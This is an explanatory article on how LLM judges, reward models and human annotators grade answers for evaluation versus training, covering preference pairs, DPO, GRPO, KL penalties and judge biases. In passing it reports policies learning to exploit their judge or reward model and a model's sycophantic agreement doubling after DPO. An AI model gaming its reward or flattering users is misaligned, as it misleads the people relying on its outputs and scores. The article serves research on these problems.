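# How LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation Differs from Labelling for Training

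## What judges, annotators and reward models do

In LLM-as-a-judge evaluation, a large language model (LLM) grades text, most often text that another model wrote. It receives a question, an answer and written instructions on what to look for, and it returns a score or a verdict. Developers adopted the method because human readers are slow and expensive, and they use it mainly to learn how good a model is. In an older practice, developers use grades as training data to adjust a model so that it produces more of what scored well. Supplying grades for that purpose is called labelling, and the people who do it are called annotators.

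The same graded answer can be used for evaluation or for training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The usual formula yields 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is also risky. Suppose a model works through the formula and recommends 150 without explaining why the dose is so much smaller, and a grader gives the reply 7 out of 10.

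A researcher can average that 7 with the grades of other replies and report the mean in a results table for people choosing between models. A training algorithm can instead use the 7 as a reward to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Replies of this kind then become more likely, or less likely if the model's other attempts at the question scored higher. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' baselines, an LLM judge rated answers from 1 to 10, and the rating, rescaled from 0 to 1, was the reward.

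A judge's grades can be used to report how good a model is or to train one. If a judge gives a reply a 7 that should have been a 5, an evaluation's results table is slightly wrong, but the model is unaffected, and a reader can regrade the reply and correct the table. In training, the same mistake affects the model's weights along with thousands of other grades, so it can't be corrected individually afterwards. A judge might therefore do well at one job and badly at the other, so *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tests both the accuracy and stability of judges' verdicts and the performance of small models trained on those judges' rewards.

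### Three kinds of grader

"Grader" is the general word for any person or model that scores or compares outputs, however the score is used. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, also counts programs as graders, such as a test suite that runs a piece of code. There is less need for judgement when a program can check the output, but this is harder for answers like the one about bicarbonate, which can give the right dose and still leave out something a doctor would want to know.

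A human annotator reads a prompt and one or more answers, usually with guidelines, and returns a rating, a choice or a comment. Anthropic lists expert review, crowdsourced judgement and spot checks among the forms of human grading, which it describes as the gold standard for quality but slow and expensive. Teams also use people to check the quality of their model-based graders.

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes the standard construction. Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions and add a linear layer on top of its final embedding layer to produce the score. They then train the model on preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt and a record of which was preferred, until the preferred answers tend to score higher.

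A reward model's score has no natural zero or unit. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, an open account of how an Amazon team trained a model, ran one public reward model over several sets of preference pairs. The preferred answers averaged 17.06 in one set and −4.23 in another. In both sets the rejected answers averaged lower than the preferred ones, and reward models are trained only to produce that ordering. Chang and colleagues warn against comparing the scores across datasets. Unlike a rating of 7 out of 10, a reward of 7 from such a model can be interpreted only by comparing it with the score of another answer.

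An LLM judge is a language model that grades answers by following written instructions. Its input usually includes the user's question, one or more answers, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer. Its output is a score or a preference, often with an explanation. The instructions can be very short. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a feature the company is retiring, includes a sample prompt with three possible scores: 1 if the answer and the reference match exactly, 0.5 if they are somewhat similar in meaning, and 0 otherwise.

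*JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM judges with reward models. An LLM judge receives its criteria with each request, so the same judge can grade both medical advice and poetry. The drawback is that its verdicts can change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers and randomness in text generation. A reward model learns its criteria from its training data and usually gives no explanation. Changing those criteria requires retraining it on new data.

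### Pointwise, pairwise and rubric grading

In pointwise grading the grader scores one answer alone. The 7 for the bicarbonate reply is a pointwise grade. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had their judges give each answer a whole number from 0 to 9. Ten possible grades leave many ties, and for training they wanted a finer signal. They therefore used the expected score,

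$$s = \sum_x x\,p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the judge assigns to grade $x$. A judge that puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 thus yields 7.4, and one that is more inclined towards the 8 yields a little more.

In pairwise grading, the grader sees two answers and picks the better one. If one reply recommends 150 milliequivalents and another recommends the full 780 at once, the grader can prefer the first without deciding how good either reply is. Comparing a model's answers with a baseline's over many prompts gives a win rate, the share of prompts on which the grader prefers the model's answer.

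The number of comparisons in pairwise grading grows quickly with the number of answers. Eight answers to one prompt need eight pointwise grades, but 28 comparisons if every pair is graded. Liu and colleagues relied mainly on pointwise scoring to avoid these extra comparisons, because their training method samples eight answers per prompt and needs a reward for each.

The two formats do not always give the same verdict, even when the same model does the grading. Sun and colleagues converted judges' pointwise scores into pairwise choices and compared these with the choices the same judges made when they saw both answers together. Agreement averaged 88.70% and was lower for weaker judges. That is high enough to treat the formats as measuring much the same preference, but the verdict still depends on the format in roughly one comparison in nine.

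A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a grader checks one by one. The bicarbonate question comes with seven. Two are essential: applying the formula correctly and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. Three are important, among them an explanation of why the first correction is only partial. One is optional, and one concerns a pitfall, failing to mention the danger of overcorrection. In one version of their method Gunjal and colleagues gave these categories weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, asked an LLM judge for a yes or no on each criterion, and computed

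$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. The weights for this question add up to 5.3. A reply that misses the explanation and the warning but meets everything else earns 3.7 of that, or 0.70. This is the 7 out of 10 again, except that anyone can now see where the missing points went.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another way to score an answer against a rubric, in which faults carry negative weights and the answer earns credit for avoiding them. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single grade from 1 to 10. This did better overall than their fixed weights, but it leaves no record of how the answer did on each item.

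### Where graders enter a model's development

Development starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to grade a reply. The resulting model continues text well but is poor at answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, shows a large pretrained model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar.

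Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers train the model to imitate good answers to prompts. Chang and colleagues used about nine million examples from 17 public datasets. Developers can use graders at this stage to select the examples worth imitating. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists dataset construction as a use of LLM judges, alongside evaluation and training.

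Preference training teaches the model which of two acceptable answers people would rather have. According to Lambert, it works largely on style and on preferences that are hard to quantify. Annotators, or an LLM judge in their place, compare pairs of answers. Developers can train the model directly on those comparisons or use them to train a reward model that grades later answers.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to each prompt. A grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the process as exploring possible solutions and reinforcing the strategies that earn a higher reward. Preference training often includes this stage too, and the combination is usually called reinforcement learning from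 human feedback (RLHF), although the human involvement may be indirect. Chang and colleagues state that their RLHF stage trains against a reward model, not human labels. The dataset that supplied their prompts included people's preferences, but the training used only the prompts.

The distance is partly due to volume. When Chang and colleagues trained their model to follow instructions, each step required grades for 4,096 new answers, 16 for each of 256 prompts. No team of annotators could keep pace, so Python functions and an LLM judge with rubrics graded the answers.

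Developers use graders differently when testing a model before release, because the weights stay fixed. They give the finished model a set of prompts, grade its responses and report the result, hoping to find problems before users do. They also test during development. Chang and colleagues compared the model after most training stages with the version each stage had started from, and used a coding benchmark to choose which version to carry forward. Such evaluations affect the final model through people's decisions, but developers don't use the grades to update the weights.

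### Names for graders

Authors do not agree on terminology. Sun and colleagues describe LLM judges as tools for evaluation and benchmarking, and reward models as the source of feedback for training. Liu and colleagues state in a footnote that they use "LLM-judge" for both. Lambert gives "LLM-as-a-judge" as another name for generative reward modelling. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* uses the term "training-time Judge", and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* calls the model that checks the rubric a verifier.

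It is clearer to name a grader by how it works and state its use separately, because the same grader can be used for both training and evaluation. Gunjal and colleagues used the same prompted model, gpt-4o-mini, to reward their policies during training and to score them afterwards, and *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports using one judge with one prompt template for both a benchmark and a reward. An LLM judge follows written instructions, while a reward model is trained to produce a number. This distinction is not perfectly sharp, since Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their judges on another model's grades. Their judges still write the grade in words and digits as any language model would, so "LLM judge" fits them better.

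All three graders do both jobs:

| Grader | Evaluation | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | Anthropic lists expert review and spot checks of a system's outputs | Lambert describes human preferences as the data for a reward model |
| Reward model | Chang and colleagues tracked its score on separate test prompts every five steps | Chang and colleagues used its score as the reward in their last stage |
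| LLM judge | Chang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 compare their model's answers with an older GPT-4's | Gunjal and colleagues used a 1–10 grade as the reward |

Of the six roles, the reward model's role in evaluation is the least secure. Chang and colleagues tracked progress with the same reward model whose score the training was meant to increase, so a higher score could mean that the answers were better or only that they suited the reward model better. For their published results, they used the LLM judge, which had no part in that stage's rewards. Measured by the judge, the stage raised the model's win rate on difficult prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%.

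## How training labels are made and used

A training label is a judgement about an answer that is used to make a small change to a policy's weights. In early systems, people made these judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected them for InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

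### Human annotation

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test to select people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful outputs. The annotators went through onboarding, worked from detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They had to infer what whoever wrote each prompt wanted, and skip the prompt if the task was very unclear.

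To train InstructGPT, OpenAI had annotators write example answers to about 13,000 prompts and used these for supervised fine-tuning. The annotators also ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each of 33,000 prompts. This saves effort because ranking nine answers yields 36 preference pairs. OpenAI then trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to grade the policy's answers to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Evaluators preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

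The same contractors also carried out the main evaluations. For training labels, Ouyang and colleagues had asked them to put helpfulness first when a user requested something potentially harmful. In the final evaluations, they asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the team really cared about. The same person could therefore correctly give an answer a good training label and a poor evaluation score.

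The annotators who made the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers. Experts agreed no more often on harder material. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently compared each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Any two of them agreed on 71.4% of the pairs, and all three agreed on 57.8%. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.428 overall, 0.503 for law and regulation, and 0.348 for the arts.

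The paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model that learns from these labels, but the true ceiling is probably higher. If 80% of experts favour one answer, two experts chosen at random agree 68% of the time, but a model that always picks the favoured answer agrees with a random expert 80% of the time. Disagreement still limits how informative any single label is, and some of it comes from people contradicting their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their own comparisons after three days and made the same choice in 68.0% of 75 cases. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". A plain preference pair doesn't include strength of preference, so developers who want only the firmer choices have to record it as well.

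### Richer labels and expert rubrics

Annotators in recent projects often do more than choose between two answers. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), they first score each answer alone for factual grounding, safety and format, then compare the answers side by side for overall quality. They can see the retrieved reference notes, so they don't have to rely on intuition about the facts. Because safety is scored separately, the developers can treat it as a minimum requirement that a pleasant style can't offset.

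Experts also write the criteria and leave the grading to others. Six specialists in travel planning and academic research wrote the rubrics for *ARISE-RL* (2026), which trains AI agents by reinforcement learning. Their handbook required every item to be a single assertion that a grader could verify independently, with an explicit condition for passing. It also explained the scoring scale with worked examples. The expert writes one rubric per task, and a grader can apply it to any number of answers produced later.

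Dataset builders can also check human and model judgments against each other. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) is a test set for reward models, but the same procedure could produce training data. Annotators with legal knowledge write a rubric, a model scores candidate answers against it, and the builders pair up answers whose scores differ clearly. A person then reviews each pair, and the builders keep only those on which the person and the model agree. This yields cleaner labels but discards the contested cases.

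Experts may not need to write the rubrics themselves. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 others. Policies trained with the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. Those trained with rubrics that a language model wrote scored 35.9% when the model had access to a reference answer and 32.0% when it did not. A single comparison can't show whether a difference of one point is real, but the results suggest that much of the experts' contribution lay in the reference answer and that a model could turn that answer into a checklist.

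### Labels made by models

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a model instead of people to label answers for harmlessness. Their assistant wrote two answers to a prompt from a collection designed to provoke harmful behaviour. A model then answered a multiple-choice question about which answer was better according to a written principle. The "constitution" consisted of only about ten such principles. The researchers mixed the resulting harmlessness preference pairs with human preference pairs for helpfulness and trained one reward model on both.

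Model labels were introduced partly to fix a flaw in the earlier human labels. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss anything controversial. Fixing this with human labels would have required collecting new ones, whereas a developer can rewrite a principle and have a model relabel the data. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant trained with model labels to earlier ones that had learned harmlessness from human labels.

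Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). Their labeller, Google's PaLM 2 model, read instructions, a text and two candidate answers numbered 1 and 2. The label was the pair of probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the next word, for example 0.6 and 0.4, so it recorded how close the choice was. The order of the answers affected the result, so the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged.

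Human evaluators preferred the policy trained with AI labels to a supervised baseline 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue. The rates for the policy trained with human labels were not significantly different, at 73% and 64%. Evaluators judged 88% of replies harmless when the policy was trained with AI labels, compared with 76% with human labels. Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model and having a language model rate each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time.

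In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used AI to label more answers than most teams could have paid people to label. They collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 scored all four answers in the same prompt, rating each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It had a written standard for each score and had to give its reasons. This produced about 256,000 graded answers and 340,000 preference pairs. A reward model trained only on this data agreed with human preferences 66.8% of the time, averaged over four datasets. Adding existing datasets to the training mix raised this to 71.0%.

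The Allen Institute for AI has published the full training data for a more recent family of models, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe. The version for ordinary chat learned from about 260,000 preference pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| Part of the data | Pairs | What decides which answer counts as better |
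|---|---|---|
| Rule-made pairs | 125,000 | A large model wrote the preferred answer and a small model the rejected one |
| Judged pairs | 125,000 | GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models |
| Multi-turn conversations | 10,000 | A stronger and a weaker model wrote the two versions of the last turn |

The developers used a rule to choose the winner in more than half of these pairs and a model in the rest, with no human labels. For the rule-made pairs, they assumed that Qwen3 32B, which has 32 billion parameters, would write a better answer than Qwen3 0.6B, which is about 50 times smaller. This assumption must be wrong for some prompts, but it is right often enough for the pairs to be useful in training.

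Ettinger and colleagues also found that a better judge did not by itself make better labels. They upgraded the judge in an UltraFeedback-style process from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and replaced the models that wrote the answers with newer ones. The trained model averaged 55.4 on their benchmarks, against 55.5 with the old preference data. They suspected that the new answers were all so good that the preferred and rejected ones differed too little. Including answers from weak models in each set raised the average to 56.3, and also using the worst answer as the rejected one raised it to 57.4. Combining these pairs with the rule-made ones raised it to 60.4.

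In both kinds of pair, the preferred answer was usually longer, because GPT-4.1 favoured longer answers and large models write more. Training on such pairs makes a policy wordy, so for chat prompts the team kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes).

### From pairs to a reward model

A preference pair has no number attached to either answer, and a reward model has to supply one. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Let $r(x, y^+)$ be the reward model's score for the preferred answer to prompt $x$, and $r(x, y^-)$ its score for the rejected one. The probability that an annotator prefers $y^+$ is then

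$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y^+)}$ gives the second form.

Training looks for the weights that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The probability of a whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its pairs. Maximising a product is equivalent to minimising the sum of the negative logarithms, so each pair contributes the loss

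$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$ and the loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the same scores would have given a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. An update widens the gap between the scores in the first case and narrows it in the second, where the gradient on the scores is larger because the prediction was further off.

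The reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 produce the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores before reinforcement learning so that the annotators' own demonstrations averaged 0.

Lee and colleagues use soft labels. If a soft label is 0.6 to 0.4, the loss is lowest when the reward model also predicts 0.6, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.41 between the two answers' scores. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as that difference grows, even if the annotator only slightly preferred one answer.

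Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each answer appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, their reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training pairs at the expense of new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses.

### Training on pairs directly

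Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs but needs no separate reward model. As *WildTrace* (2026) explains, it adjusts the policy itself to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It does so by putting a different quantity in the place of the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the policy assigns to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $\beta$ is a constant the developers choose. An answer's "reward" is how much more probable it has become since this stage began. The loss is the same Bradley-Terry loss as before.

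At the start, the policy and the copy are identical, so both rewards are 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and, after some training, the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen by 5 and that of the rejected answer has fallen by 3. The difference in reward is $0.1 \times 8 = 0.8$, and the loss is again 0.37.

In DPO, the label changes the policy's weights directly. The drawback is that the policy learns only from answers already in the dataset, which it may not have written. All the answers in the Olmo 3 pairs came from other models. On two of the benchmarks that Ettinger and colleagues tracked, performance stopped improving after roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, so they treated dataset size as a setting to tune.

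### One step of reinforcement learning

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how good the policy's answer is likely to be. GRPO drops that model and instead compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt.

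A step begins with a batch of prompts. The policy writes $G$ answers to each, 64 in the case of *DeepSeekMath*. The grader gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{sd}(r)},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\text{sd}(r)$ is their standard deviation.

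If four replies to the bicarbonate question receive grades of 7, 6, 4 and 3, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.58, so the advantages are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. If the grades were 9, 9, 7 and 7 instead, the mean would be 8 and the standard deviation 1, so each reply with a 7 would have an advantage of −1 and training would make it less likely, whereas the 7 in the first group makes its reply more likely. Four identical grades produce advantages of 0 and no learning, so Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups and sample others to fill the batch.

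The update then raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it in an answer with a negative one. All tokens in an answer share one advantage, so the update treats a sound calculation and a careless closing sentence in the same answer alike. Clipping prevents any single batch from moving the policy too far. When Liu and colleagues trained their judges with GRPO, they set the limits so that raising a token's probability in an answer with a positive advantage no longer improved the objective once that probability was 30% above its value when the policy sampled the token. The policy then generates new answers, and the process repeats.

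Dividing by the standard deviation puts all prompts on a common scale but hides how large the differences between grades were. Grades of 9, 7, 7 and 5 lead to the same advantages as 7.01, 7.00, 7.00 and 6.99, so a tiny fluctuation in the judge's probabilities can affect training as much as a real difference in quality. Ettinger and colleagues left the division out because it gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always too easy or too hard for the policy. Lambert points out that without the division, questions the policy almost always gets wrong count for less, although a rare correct answer to one of them may be just what the policy should learn from.

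### The penalty for drifting

A reward model is reliable only for answers somewhat like those it learned from, and a policy that pursues its score far enough can find answers that score well without being good. Developers therefore often charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the standard objective as

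$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a constant $\lambda$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers the policy writes. The divergence is 0 when the policy matches the starting model and grows as the two diverge. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, an answer that is ten times as likely as it was under the starting model has a penalty of $0.1 \times \log 10$, or about 0.23. Making that answer more likely improves the objective only if its reward exceeds that of the alternatives by more than the difference in penalties.

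Ouyang and colleagues subtracted the KL penalty from the reward at every token, while *DeepSeekMath* put it in the training objective with a coefficient of 0.04. In DPO, the frozen copy of the model in the reward has a similar function. More recent projects often omit the penalty. Ettinger and colleagues removed it to allow larger changes to the model and saw no instability or over-optimisation. Liu and colleagues left it out because they found it did not improve performance, though some of their policies learned to exploit the judge.

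### What makes a label useful for training

GRPO compares only answers that the policy has just written to the same prompt, so a grader that reliably separates excellent answers from terrible ones is of little use if the policy writes neither. Razin and colleagues formalized this using reward variance, the spread of a reward model's scores over the answers a given policy is likely to produce. They proved that the time needed to raise the true quality of a policy's answers by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of that variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

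A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues proved that training with such a model can be slower than training with one that ranks most pairs incorrectly but clearly separates the likely answers. Their proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer, but their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Because the variance in scores depends on the policy as well as the reward model, a reward model can work well for one policy and poorly for another.

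The relevant answers also change as training proceeds. *DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of a simple method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. One version used answers from the starting model, and the other used answers from the current policy. The two did about equally well early on, when the models were still similar, but fresh answers had a clear advantage later. Labels go out of date in the same way. Lee and colleagues warn that a reward model becomes "stale" as the policy's answers grow less like the ones the reward model was trained on. *DeepSeekMath* addressed this by retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers, mixed with 10% of the older data.

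Training labels can be used without anyone reading them. A person choosing between two models needs to know what a score means, but the GRPO formula uses an answer's grade only to calculate how far it is above or below the other grades in the group. The rule-made preference pairs in Olmo 3 include no reasons for preferring one answer to the other.

Reading the labels might not reveal their effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the smaller Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or agreeing with users to please them, more than doubled after DPO. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) examined Tülu 3, an earlier open recipe in which GPT-4o labelled the preference data. Where GPT-4o and Tülu's base model favoured different brands, DPO moved Tülu's choices towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 percentage points (90% interval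 2 to 14), even though the preference pairs almost never mentioned those brands. The estimate is approximate because the researchers had to query a later release of GPT-4o than the one that made the labels.

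## How judge verdicts become a measurement

Unlike training labels, evaluation scores are meant for people to read. Suppose a developer announces that an LLM judge preferred a new model's answers to an older model's on 62% of 5,000 prompts. A reader wants to know whether people would also prefer the new model, and by how much. How well the reader can infer this from the 62% depends on how the developer collected the verdicts and how often the judge was wrong.

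### From verdicts to a win rate

In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues divide an automatic ranking into four parts: the prompts, the judge, the type of judgement and the method of combining verdicts. The developer has to fix all four in advance, including the exact version of the judge, the wording of its instructions and the baseline's answers. Otherwise a change in the set-up between two tests can look like a difference between the models.

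The order of the answers can sway a judge, so careful evaluators ask for a verdict in each order. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, did this with the models' names hidden. A model won only if the judge chose it both times, and any other outcome was a tie, worth half a win to each model. A model's win rate is its average result over all prompts, counting a win as one and a tie as half. To rank more than two models, they fitted the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models, but they estimated one strength per model instead of one score per answer.

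The last step is to attach an uncertainty. If there are no ties, the standard error of the 62% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{5000}} \approx 0.007,$$

which gives a 95% interval from 60.7% to 63.3%. This interval allows only for the luck of which prompts the developer happened to draw. As *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) points out, the usual practice treats the judge as perfectly accurate.

A judge can also give different scores to the same answer on different runs. To reduce the resulting error, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, use more of a fixed number of queries on the answers whose scores vary most. Their method needed almost half as many queries as the closest practical alternatives to reach the same worst-case error. Repeating queries averages out random variation, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as always favouring longer answers.

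### MT-Bench and the catalogue of biases

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of LLM judges. MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing and maths, and each question has a follow-up. In one, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions. GPT-4 compared all the pairs of answers, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes.

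On the first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures leave out ties and verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places. With both included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between humans. The 85% figure covers only 859 of the 1,343 comparisons. It also depends on which models are compared, because agreement rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

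The same study tested judges for several biases. To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues generated two similar answers to each question with GPT-3.5 and had each judge compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. The test was hard because even people could not always tell the answers apart. To measure length bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 8.7% of the time.

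The results on self-preference were less clear. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to decide whether models favour their own answers. GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials, including on a problem it could solve when asked separately. The failures fell to 3 of 20 when the researchers had it solve each problem first and then showed it that solution as a reference.

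Newer judges have the same biases to a lesser degree. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges by reversing the order of the answers. The smallest, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, changed 32.0% of its verdicts, and MiniMax models changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. Some of these changes are random rather than caused by position, so *Judging the Judges*, by Shi, Ma and colleagues, measured the stability of repeated verdicts separately from their consistency across positions.

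*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Its human annotators also made inconsistent choices on about a third of pairs in complex tasks.

The list of known biases has also grown. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers twelve and reports that strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remain highly susceptible to several of them. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges on safety evaluations and found that surface features such as an apologetic tone could significantly distort judgments of which source of answers was safer.

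Arena, which runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboards, had twelve models judge 1,460 comparisons on which users had already voted. It reported in September 2026 that the judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than humans did, and that most also favoured models from their own family. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate deserved self-preference from bias.

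### Removing a known bias after grading

Swapping the order of the answers deals with position bias while the judge is grading. Length bias needs a different remedy, because evaluators can't swap the lengths of two answers. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions in which a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) removes length bias after the grading, using regression to estimate what the win rate would have been if the two models' answers had been equally long.

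They first fitted a formula that predicts the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\text{sd}(\Delta)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right).$$

The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ measures how much better the model is than the baseline overall. $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $\text{sd}(\Delta)$ is its standard deviation, and $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, levels off for large values, so each further increase in length has less effect. The last term accounts for instructions that are unusually easy or hard for the baseline. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the resulting probabilities over all instructions.

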